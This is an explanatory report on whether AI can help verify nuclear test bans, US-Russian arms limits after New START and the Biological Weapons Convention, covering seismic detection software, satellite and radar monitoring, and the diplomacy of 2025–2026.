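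NET-VISA had not replaced the older system by 2023. That year, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, by Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, described tests of a version set up for full operation. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues were concerned that an error in the software's weekly retraining could disrupt the whole service. They trained it on about ten years of data instead of three months. The share of the analysts' events that it found rose only from 77% to 78%, but a model that does not change every week is easier to check. Their scoring system counts a missed event as about ten times worse than a false one. This is reasonable when an analyst reviews the output, because the analyst can delete a false event but may never see a missed one.

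### Learning from the full recording

NET-VISA starts from the list of arrivals, so it cannot recover a signal too weak to pass a station's threshold. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) introduces a successor, SIGVISA, that works on the recordings themselves. Events in the same place produce similar wave patterns because the waves cross the same rock, and SIGVISA uses this similarity. Five North Korean nuclear tests, for example, left closely matching traces at one station. Software can use the pattern from past events to detect a new one from a faint signal, sometimes at a single station.

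Matching seismic signals to those of earlier events does not work in places with no recorded events, and a state could choose such a place for a secret test. The SIGVISA monitoring system therefore uses detailed patterns from earlier events where it has them and a general model of wave shapes elsewhere. In a test on data from the western United States, it found three times as many events as earlier systems, and its average location error was a quarter of theirs.

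Newer detectors use deep learning, in which a large neural network learns patterns from examples. One such network, a "phase picker", learns from recordings that people have labelled to mark when each type of wave arrives. It could replace the simple threshold at each station. In *Scaling Up Data-Driven Earthquake Monitoring*, Ni (2026) compiled 21 years of recordings from the Pacific Northwest into a benchmark data set that improved such pickers' performance.

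Success on regional earthquake networks may not carry over to the test-ban network, because regional networks have many sensors close to the events, while the CTBTO's stations may be thousands of kilometres away. There are also very few examples of what the CTBTO most wants to detect. North Korea's six nuclear tests are the only ones known this century, and it did not try to avoid detection in any of them. In September 2025, the CTBTO held a panel, *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing*, on how machine learning and related tools could support its work.

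### Measuring the smallest tests on site

Some nuclear experiments are too small for any distant sensor to detect. Nuclear-armed states compress plutonium with ordinary explosives inside underground steel vessels to study how it behaves. Most of these states read the test-ban treaty as allowing such experiments if they are "subcritical", meaning that no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs. In 2019 the United States accused Russia, and possibly China, of conducting experiments that were not subcritical.

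*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li et al., 2026) examines whether inspectors could measure the size of such an experiment months later. When plutonium atoms split, they leave radioactive products that emit gamma rays at known energies. The more atoms split, the stronger these gamma rays are relative to those from the leftover plutonium. But this ratio also depends on things inspectors may not know, such as the date of the experiment, the amount of plutonium and the thickness of the steel.

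The researchers dealt with this by simulating many cases. They combined 1,000 explosive yields, from the equivalent of 0.1 milligrams of TNT up to one tonne, with 11 delays between test and measurement, six vessel thicknesses, ten masses of plutonium, two shapes of plutonium and five measuring times. With ten noisy versions of each case, that made 66 million gamma spectra. They reduced each usable spectrum to 82 ratios and trained several kinds of model on them. The best was XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

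The model was right more than 95% of the time about whether a test exceeded a limit of 1 kg of TNT, even when the yield was within 100 g of the limit. With a limit of 10 kg, it wrongly cleared 2% of 13 kg tests and wrongly flagged 13% of 9 kg tests. When the model estimated the yield itself, its average error was 12.4%.

All of these figures come from simulations, and the researchers do not expect much real data to become available. The model also performed poorly on cases outside the range of its training, so its estimate for an unusual experiment could be wrong. Knowing the yield is also not always enough to tell whether an experiment was lawful, because gamma rays do not directly show whether the chain reaction sustained itself. Earlier work by the same team found that a subcritical experiment cannot yield more than a few tens of grams, so a clearly larger yield would show a breach, while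 a smaller one could be lawful or not. The researchers suggest that states might do better to agree on a yield limit, which inspectors could check more easily.

The method also requires a state to admit inspectors and show them the right vessel, because the simulated detector sits only 20 cm away from it. The method could therefore help a state prove that a declared experiment was lawful, but it would not reveal a hidden test. Similar software can identify radioactive isotopes in weak or noisy spectra. This might be more useful for remote monitoring, since radionuclide stations have to do the same with their air samples.

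### The events of 22 June 2020

A 2026 dispute showed how little a very small signal may reveal. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). ThePrint quotes him as saying that China had used "decoupling" to hide its testing. Decoupling means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock as seismic waves.

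Setting off a nuclear test in an underground cavity can weaken its seismic signal. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) estimates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide an explosion of around 1,000 tonnes. Even a tunnel-shaped space can weaken the signal by a factor of five to ten, so the same blast might look roughly like one of 100 to 200 tonnes. In hard rock, however, radioactive material may escape through cracks and reveal the test.

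On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this. Eleven days later, another US official, Christopher Yeaw, described a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan, 720 km from China's test site at Lop Nur, according to the Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and said the data did not fit mining. US officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* said the station was part of the treaty's network.

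The CTBTO then confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small events in the area, 12 seconds apart. Their estimated locations are about 60 km from each other, though positions based on such weak signals can be far off. The network can identify explosions consistent with a nuclear test down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, and these events were far smaller. The CTBTO said it could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

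Detecting a tremor is easier than identifying its cause. Explosions push outward in all directions, so they tend to produce strong P waves compared with their S waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault and the S waves are usually stronger. When a signal is very weak, noise can make this comparison unreliable. Even if the signal clearly came from an explosion, the explosion could be chemical rather than nuclear. The magnitude doesn't reveal the size of the blast either, since a small charge packed tightly in rock and a larger one in a cavity can produce tremors of similar magnitude.

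China rejected the charge, and its Foreign Ministry accused Washington of inventing excuses to resume its own tests (Zhou, *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*, 2026). As of 17 February, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the US claim, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

Kitov searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 again, looking for signals that matched those of 76 past events in the region. He found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests that most were mine blasts or other industrial activity. Analysts had not reviewed the possible events. Kitov did not know the exact time of the alleged test and did not link any of them to it.

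The search shows that more sensitive detectors, whether they use pattern matching or AI, are likely to find more small events, nearly all of them innocent. Someone will have to explain each one that looks suspicious. Mistakes are possible even with larger signals, as in 1997, when US officials wrongly suspected a Russian test after an earthquake under the Kara Sea. Member states also receive the raw data, so they can reach their own conclusions.

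On 30 September 2026, a US government agency set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The blast imitated a decoupled nuclear test in a tunnel (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). Because its size and setting are known, recordings of it could help researchers train and test detectors of decoupled tests. But the recordings could not show whether a similar signal from another country came from a nuclear device.

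### Three inspections or seven

Governments faced the same problem in 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet government feared that they would spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not results from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

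Supporters and opponents of a full test ban also argued about decoupling, which means setting off a test in a cavity to hide it. Opponents assumed this would be fairly easy, and treated any remaining chance of success as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the radioactive material and avoid leaving other traces. Both sides made technical claims, but they could not use science to decide how much risk to accept.

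Scientists eventually agreed on much of the technical groundwork. An international group of experts spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods, many of which became part of the 1996 treaty's system. Governments could jointly test AI detectors in a similar way, using recordings of known earthquakes, mine blasts and cavity explosions. If they agreed on the detectors' error rates in advance, they would have less to argue about after the next suspicious tremor.

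## Could satellites and AI replace inspectors of nuclear arsenals?

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Satellites can already count most of the missiles and bombers it covered, and AI can speed up searching their images. But neither can reveal what is inside a warhead, and satellites could count the warheads on a missile only if its owner opened the missile as they passed overhead.

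### What ended with New START

For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps US and Russian strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. New START had capped warheads, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), the inspections were a reliable way to confirm the information that each side gave the other.

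According to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), visits let inspectors count re-entry vehicles, read the identification tag on a launcher, and use a radiation detector to check objects that the hosts said were not nuclear.

These visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and a US attempt to resume them in August 2022 failed, according to the Arms Control Association. They had still not resumed when the treaty expired. Even so, in January 2025 the US State Department had high confidence that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations. The evidence is good for large violations but weaker for small ones. The United States also still had a baseline from a decade of inspections and data exchanges.

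*The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), a briefing from the Deep Cuts Commission expert group, similarly argues that each side can probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but will grow less sure about the number of deployed warheads without notifications and inspections.

### The proposal for cooperative technical means

Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, propose to narrow this gap with "cooperative technical means", agreed steps by which states make their weapons easier for each other to observe remotely. Under the older arrangement, states promised only not to interfere with their rivals' satellites.

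The plan is for a temporary agreement, for a period when Russia will not admit inspectors. It could be informal, so it would not need ratification. The 1979 SALT II agreement is a precedent. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries observed it until 1986, using satellites and other intelligence to check on each other.

The two governments would first recommit to New START's limits and resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of their deployed weapons. They would also notify each other when they produced or eliminated a weapon. AI could then compare these declarations with satellite images. If an image showed four bombers at a base, for example, AI could detect a discrepancy only if the owner had declared how many should be there.

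Both sides would also renew their promise not to interfere with satellites, and a joint commission would handle technical questions and disputes. Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies, while radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Companies now sell both kinds of image. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that several companies can photograph details of 25 cm or smaller, and that larger fleets can cover the globe every day at 50 cm. A government could publish a commercial image as evidence of a violation without revealing what its secret satellites can see.

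### Counting launchers

Missile silos are the easiest launchers to find. A silo for the US Minuteman missile required a hole about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, and digging it left some 1,100 cubic metres of earth beside it.

People, not AI, made the best-known recent discovery of this kind. Korda describes how a colleague, Hans Kristensen, used a Chinese state media video to locate a training area where inflatable domes covered silos under construction. In 2021, Korda and other researchers looked for similar domes elsewhere and found three more fields, with room for 320 silos. The domes were partly meant to hide the silos from satellites. A classifier trained only on pictures of finished silos would have had no examples of domes to learn from.

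AI has a clearer role at air bases, where satellites can produce far more images than analysts have time to study. Morić and Korda illustrate this with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian base, in which an algorithm detected aircraft and sorted them by type. Under their plan, such software would count the bombers in any weather. When the sky cleared, it would direct a sharper optical satellite to photograph a code painted on each aircraft, and remote inspectors would use the code to check whether the aircraft was at its declared base.

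The codes would help because the visible differences between aircraft can be tiny. Nuclear-capable B-52 bombers have a fin on each side that other B-52s lack, but each fin is only about 30 cm long, or one pixel in a commercial image with 30 cm resolution.

Mobile missile launchers are harder to count because they move and often sit under shelters. To make counting possible, their owner would mark them and bring them into the open for a satellite, on a schedule or on request. Software could count the marked vehicles, but not those still inside a shelter or out on patrol. Because tools that track launchers could also help an enemy target them, the owner could remove or hide simple markings when a launcher left its base.

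Inspectors under New START had trouble with mobile launchers too. After the United States announced an inspection, the Russian base had an hour before it had to lock down, which was often long enough to drive the launchers away.

Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are large and metallic, so optical and radar satellites can count them in port. If a submarine used an underground base, its owner would have to announce its departure and show it to the satellites before it went to sea.

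### Looking inside silos and missiles

An inspecting state would also want to know whether a launcher held a missile. It would choose a silo or a docked submarine and name a time, and the host would open the silo door or the submarine's hatches as a satellite passed.

Commercial images may not be sharp enough for this. In one image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could see five bumps in the tubes, but could not tell whether they were missile canisters or seals to keep water out. Government satellites can take sharper images. In 2019 Donald Trump posted a secret photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and analysts worked out that the US satellite that took it could resolve details of 10 cm or less.

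Morić and Korda think images this sharp could probably show whether a silo was loaded, given good weather and the host's cooperation. A dishonest host might put an inflatable missile in an empty silo or a cover over a real missile. An honest host could help by lighting the silo, painting the missile's covering a distinctive colour or placing a radar reflector in an empty silo.

Satellites would also watch for crews loading missiles between these checks. Loading an SS-18, a very large Russian missile, takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass over more than once every 12 hours. The cranes and support vehicles are visible even in fairly coarse images, at a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, and AI could flag them across hundreds of silos. Analysts would then have to judge whether a crew was adding a missile or doing maintenance, and might become suspicious only after an unusual number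 of "maintenance" visits.

Counting warheads would require even more cooperation. The host would remove the front covering of a chosen missile and leave its re-entry vehicles exposed while a satellite passed. AI would contribute little, because a person can easily count ten objects in a photograph. A reliable count would depend more on the inspecting side choosing the missile and the host having no time to remove extra re-entry vehicles before the satellite arrives.

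Remote checks would disrupt a base less than visits do, so states might accept more of them. If a state had put too many warheads on one in ten of its missiles, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and 30 checks about a 96% chance.

Even a perfect count could include decoys, because nobody can tell from orbit whether a re-entry vehicle holds a nuclear warhead. Proving that an object is a real warhead is difficult even at close range. Morić and Korda therefore treat the count as an upper limit on the number of warheads. They see little reason for a state to pass off decoys as warheads, unless it plans to claim credit for dismantling them.

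The alternative is a counting rule, which treats every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, as New START did for bombers. Nobody would need to open a missile, but the official total could be far from the real one. If a missile counted as four warheads but could carry ten, its owner could add six without breaking the rule.

### How radar can reveal a passing truck

New START did not limit warheads in storage or those for shorter-range weapons. The United States has about 200 shorter-range warheads and Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. Morić and Korda suggest two ways to monitor them. If trust improved, inspectors would first visit sites declared to hold no warheads to confirm that they held none. Satellites would then watch for new construction or large deliveries. The initial visits would bring back some inspectors. At sites that did hold warheads, countries would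 have to give notice before moving large vehicles in or out, and radar would look for the vehicles' tracks.

The method uses synthetic aperture radar, in which a satellite sends out pulses as it flies and combines the echoes into one sharp image. Each echo has a strength and a phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which it returns. The phase depends on how far the wave has travelled. Each pixel combines echoes from many stones and lumps of soil. If the satellite later returns to almost the same position and nothing on the ground has moved, the combined echo will be almost the same.

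Software measures this similarity, called coherence, by comparing a small patch of pixels in two images:

coherence = |Σ s₁s₂*| ÷ √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the echoes from the same pixel on the two dates, written as complex numbers that contain both strength and phase. The asterisk reverses the sign of the phase, so the phase of the product is the difference between the two phases. Σ sums these products over the patch. Coherence is 1 if the pattern of echoes is unchanged and close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

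A truck lowers the coherence because its tyres shift the surface of the road. Many radar satellites use waves about 3 cm long. If a tyre pushes a grain of sand 3 mm further from the satellite, the wave travels an extra 6 mm there and back, a fifth of its length. The grains move by different amounts, so their echoes no longer add up as they did before. The truck's path appears as a dark line on a map of coherence, even if the road looks the same in an ordinary photograph. The same technique revealed military vehicle tracks in fields near Yelnya, in Russia, before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

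AI could compare each new image with the site's normal pattern and alert analysts to unusual changes. The host could cover access roads with compacted sand to make tracks clearer, or lay metal chains across the roads that a truck would have to move. It could also put concrete blocks in front of the bunkers so that nobody could remove a weapon without heavy equipment.

Even with these measures, the evidence would not be conclusive. Rain, snow and growing plants also lower coherence, and a track shows only that something passed between the times the two images were taken, not what it carried. Morić and Korda acknowledge that a state could probably move a few weapons unnoticed, although larger movements would be harder to hide. The IAEA already uses a similar radar method to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear facilities.

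### How well AI finds missile sites

Most published tests of AI on this kind of search involve easier targets. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for air-defence missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The area, roughly the size of Portugal, contained 16 known sites.

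In an earlier study of the same area, published in 2017, a neural network picked out about 2,100 possible locations. A person could review them in about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than searching the whole area by eye. The study also added two newer sites to the known list.

The 2020 study used a better network and added a second step. After this network flagged a possible site, other networks searched the site for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and a final program combined the results.

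| Method | Real sites found, out of 16 | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for whole sites only | 16 | 338 |
| Also looking for parts, without missing a site | 16 | 39 |
| Also looking for parts, with the best overall balance | 15 | 11 |

The second step removed most of the false detections. But the version with the fewest mistakes also missed a real site, which in verification is usually a worse error than a false detection.

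The study also shows why a high accuracy score can mislead. The main network was right 99.4% of the time on a test set in which one image in five showed a real site, but in a real search nearly every image shows empty countryside. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy could make 88,000 errors across 10,000 square kilometres, because it has to judge millions of small overlapping images.

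These results are somewhat optimistic even for air-defence sites. The researchers tried more than 200 combinations of methods on the same 16 sites and reported the best, which might do worse on other sites. The sites also had a distinctive layout, and nobody had altered them to fool the software.

The researchers also had only 101 Chinese sites outside the search area to train on, so they made thousands of altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it. They adjusted one setting to match the usual distance between launch pads in China. A system trained this way might perform poorly in Russia, where sites could be laid out differently.

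Image-recognition models have improved greatly since 2020, but they still need examples of what each country's weapons look like. The Union of Concerned Scientists' staff profile *Sara Al-Sayed* describes her research on how biased training data might distort the interpretation of information about strategic weapons. She has also worked on creating synthetic satellite images with game engines, the software used to build video games. These images can supply more examples, but won't include features their designers don't know about.

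### The case for a second-best plan

Morić and Korda present their plan as a substitute for a treaty that the two governments are unlikely to negotiate soon. They expect it to be worse than on-site inspection at first and hope it will eventually allow inspectors to return. They argue mainly that a large build-up would still be visible, and that hiding one would require a growing amount of secret infrastructure.

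They are more optimistic about the long term, and think confidence in the counts of missiles, bombers and submarines could then approach the level under New START. No trial has shown this. Reaching that level would depend on both sides continuing to open silos and expose missiles for years, and either could stop as easily as Russia stopped inspections.

Other experts have generally seen satellites as an addition to inspections. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) argued that remote monitoring could complement visits and make verification more robust and less intrusive. While New START was still in force, Inkstick's *Quit Playing Games With New START* called US intelligence "a complement, not a substitute" for inspections.

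Morić and Korda reply that inspections rarely uncovered violations directly, and that a state's refusal to cooperate is a better warning. This is partly true, but inspections may have found few violations because the risk of inspection deterred cheating. Inspectors also have no access in 2026, so the alternative to cooperative monitoring is satellites alone, which would be worse.

Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a summary of a July meeting of 20 specialists, similarly says that AI-supported remote sensing may help where access is restricted. But it says inspectors would need to understand where the data came from, how uncertain the results were and how a state might deceive the software. It also warns that better tools cannot settle a political dispute when a state refuses to cooperate.

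### What governments did in 2026

In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for another year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), Russia's foreign minister said that Washington needed only to announce that it would do the same, without any negotiations. The offer would have kept the limits without restoring the checks that Russia stopped in 2023.

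Just after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal understanding that the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", and he expected them to be long and technical (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

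Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Cooperative monitoring might also be harder for China to accept, since it has kept the number and location of its weapons secret.

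The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's statement did not repeat China's usual demand that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts before it joins arms control, which may be a change in China's position. None of the three governments appears to have publicly taken up the idea of opening silos or missiles to each other's satellites.

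## Could AI verify the ban on biological weapons?

In September 2025 President Donald Trump promised that the United States would lead the creation of an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty with no inspectorate. No public design appears to have followed. Researchers have suggested a smaller role for AI, comparing what states report about their biological work with public records. This could help governments decide what to ask each other, but it could not by itself show that a state was making weapons.

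### Why the 2001 protocol failed

The treaty's members have tried to add checks before. In 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a protocol, or legally binding addition to the treaty. The chairman's 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, allowed visits to those sites, and created an organisation to investigate suspected breaches.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. US officials argued that the visits would probably not catch a cheat but could expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Because the group worked by consensus, the US rejection ended the negotiations. The debate over verification has largely stagnated since then (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

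Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, also reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because biotechnology is dual-use. The treaty's definition of a weapon adds to the difficulty. Its "general purpose criterion" bans everything relevant to biological weapons unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Inspectors would therefore have to identify the bacteria a laboratory keeps and judge why it keeps them.

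NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) defends this broad definition because it covers technologies that nobody foresaw in 1972. But it identifies the treaty's critical weakness as the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of verification. To address this, it proposes indicators covering technical risk, oversight by senior officials, negligence and transparency.

Newer technology makes it less obvious what to search for. According to *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), from the US military research institute INSS, the "weapon" may now be a workflow of data, design software, DNA synthesis and fermentation that people can spread across several countries. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) similarly finds that facility inspections and lists of dangerous pathogens are increasingly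 inadequate.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could prove a state has no weapons programme, but weaker reasons to give up on checks, because nuclear and chemical inspections do not give certainty either. Some methods have also improved since 2001. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) points to new ways of searching public information and to microbial forensics, which investigators use to trace a microbe's source. Revill adds that a gap remains between what is technically possible and the views of the treaty's members.

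### The American proposal

Trump made his promise at the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He blamed reckless experiments abroad for the COVID-19 pandemic and said many countries were continuing dangerous research. His administration, he said, would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

The passage took less than two minutes of Trump's 58-minute speech, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the blog The Trench by Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years. Trump appeared to read the promise from a prepared text, so Zanders assumes the whole administration had approved it. But neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

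The speech surprised diplomats because Washington had long resisted verification proposals, though its position had already softened a little in 2021, when a senior US official, Bonnie Jenkins, proposed a new working group under the treaty (CBW Events, 2022). Russia quickly called Trump's idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel, even though Moscow had spent years spreading disinformation about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine.

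More detail came almost three months later, on 15 December 2025, when the United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva alongside the annual meeting of the treaty's members. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three discussion questions, starting with "What exactly is AI?" The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who later accused China of a secret nuclear test. He said that AI could strengthen the treaty's implementation and "possibly support eventual verification measures", and listed several uses.

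| Use that DiNanno listed | How it might help to check compliance |
|---|---|
| Improving states' confidence-building reports and helping officials fill them in | Analysts would have more complete reports to compare |
| Flagging research that might be a problem | Analysts would get leads from published work, though a weapons programme is unlikely to publish |
| Monitoring supply chains | Unusual purchases might point to an undeclared site |
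| Detecting and investigating biological incidents, including attribution (working out who was responsible) | Investigators would have better evidence after a suspected attack or leak |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Companies might stop a terrorist from buying dangerous sequences, but a government could make its own DNA |

Most of these uses would improve reporting, law enforcement or public health. Only some could produce evidence about whether a government was complying with the ban, and DiNanno did not explain how to collect or judge that evidence. He returned to verification in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" but did not mention AI.

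### A weak plan and a political opening

Zanders concludes that Trump had no concrete verification system in mind. The United States had submitted no working paper on the idea, and officials from three other departments used the Geneva event mainly to describe general uses of AI, such as designing vaccines. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to prepare AI for verification and ensure it would be effective, the speakers avoided the questions.

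Fluegel agrees that AI could not close the treaty's verification gap alone, but he thinks experts paid too much attention to the technical weaknesses. In his view, the important change was that a US president, Donald Trump, had shown interest in strengthening the treaty. He suggests that other members could sustain that interest by proposing projects that suit Trump's aims. For example, the United States could supply American AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and treaty reports. This would serve the treaty's promise of scientific cooperation and promote US technology abroad.

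The two views are compatible, because a vague promise can still start a useful negotiation. But Fluegel wrote before the Geneva event and warned that the opportunity was already fading. The actions of US diplomats in 2026 give his hope only limited support. They joined the consensus on setting up a group to discuss verification but questioned references to legally binding measures.

### What AI could compare

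The Georgetown Security Studies Review article *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes using AI to check the confidence-building reports that states exchange each year against public sources such as scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchasing notices. The software would produce leads for people to review.

Suppose a fictional country, Karsia, reports that it has one biodefence institute. The reporting forms cover details such as the institute's location, staff numbers and policy on publishing research, but not a list of its purchases. The software first translates ten years of Karsia's reports and finds that three differently translated names refer to the same institute. It then searches public records for the institute's name, address and researchers, and looks for changes from the usual pattern.

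| Subject | Karsia's report | Public records |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | One institute at one address | A purchasing notice from the institute gives a second address 40 km away |
| Publications | Researchers may publish their work | The institute's output fell from 24 papers a year to five |
| Purchases | The form does not ask | Someone ordered two 500-litre fermenters and a freeze dryer for the second address |
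| Staffing | 60 people, unchanged for five years | The institute placed 30 job adverts in 18 months, mostly for production engineers |

An analyst would first check the original documents. The second address might be a warehouse, or the software might have confused two institutes with similar names. If the records are correct, Karsia's report may be incomplete, and the institute seems to be moving from research towards production.

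They do not show what Karsia plans to produce. It might be building a factory for animal vaccines, which the forms do not cover because they ask only about human vaccines. The factory would need fermenters and engineers, and researchers who moved there might stop publishing. Karsia could also be expanding secret but lawful work on defences against biological attack, or preparing to make a weapon.

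One new factory would explain all four mismatches, so an analyst should not count them as four independent signs of a weapons programme. It would be more useful to look for evidence that a vaccine business would normally produce, such as safety trials, a licence application and eventually sales. If none of these appeared after several years, that would be more suspicious than the fermenters, although the project might simply have failed. If they did appear, Karsia could still be using a real vaccine factory as cover.

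The Georgetown proposal includes a procedure for resolving such cases. Other states would tell Karsia what the software had flagged and why, and give it time to reply in writing. If questions remained, they could use Article V of the treaty, under which members consult each other about problems. Karsia might send a copy of its vaccine licence or invite foreign scientists to the factory. If Karsia refused to answer, other governments would have more reason to worry, but it might only be protecting a company's secrets.

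An incomplete report is not necessarily a breach of the treaty either, because the duty to report is politically but not legally binding. A perfect match would not rule out a secret programme in Karsia, because the software can compare only what someone has written down, and such a programme may recruit privately, publish nothing and buy its equipment through an ordinary company.

### Who files reports

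The biggest practical problem with this method is missing data. The treaty had 190 members after two countries joined in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Only 113 submitted reports that year, and 74 of those restricted access to them, according to the Georgetown article. Outsiders could read reports from 39 countries, about a fifth of the membership. A system run for the member states might get access to the restricted reports, but it would have no reports from the other 77 countries.

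Software that relies on public data would examine open countries most closely. It could flag something odd among the thousands of laboratory contracts that an open state publishes, but it would have no records to check for a state that publishes nothing. Comparing each state with its own past would reduce this bias, as would reporting "not enough information" for a secretive state instead of a clean result, but neither would supply the missing information. A state could also plant false records to distort the results or to cast suspicion on a rival.

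The Georgetown article recommends a one-year voluntary trial that uses existing reports and public data. The organisers would measure whether reports became more complete, how many questions states resolved, how many states took part and whether they found the process fair. These are sensible measures of better reporting, but they would not show whether the software can find a weapons programme. To test that, researchers could hide invented programmes in realistic data and count how many the software found and how many innocent projects it flagged.

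The system would also need staff to run it. The treaty's support unit in Geneva has four full-time staff, and the draft plan that members were negotiating in late 2025 would raise that to seven. Those seven would have several other new tasks, so they could not also investigate a steady flow of AI leads. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) notes that bodies such as the World Health Organization could help clarify an ambiguous event, but that giving expert information is not the same as deciding whether a state has complied.

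AI could do more if states allowed visits or investigations. It could help a team choose which buildings to visit, trace purchases and analyse microbes from a suspected attack. The accuracy of genetic and environmental detection is a separate problem.

### Negotiations in 2025 and 2026

Members of the treaty returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. They gave it 60 days of substantive meetings over four years and required it to adopt its report by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chairman circulated that October, would set up another working group to develop a verification system.

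The new group would consider on-site and off-site checks, mandatory declarations, rapid investigations of alleged breaches and possibly a permanent organisation. The draft's section on verification does not mention AI, but it would let the group examine scientific developments that make new measures possible. The draft also encourages states to test possible measures with industry, which could include a trial of AI. Mandatory declarations would probably help AI analysis more than better software would, because analysts could compare similar information from every member.

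The working group failed to finish its report in December 2025, and the annual meeting that followed lasted only one day because Russia blocked its agenda. By February 2026 states clearly agreed that the new verification group should exist, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie. But they disagreed about whether all its measures would have to be legally binding. Some argued that voluntary verification cannot work, while others wanted a mix of binding and voluntary measures.

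They also disagreed about what the group should verify. The United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Some other countries wanted to include Article X, on sharing biological knowledge and equipment for peaceful purposes. An AI system would look for signs of weapons work under the American approach, and might also have to examine whether states were wrongly refusing to share technology under the broader one.

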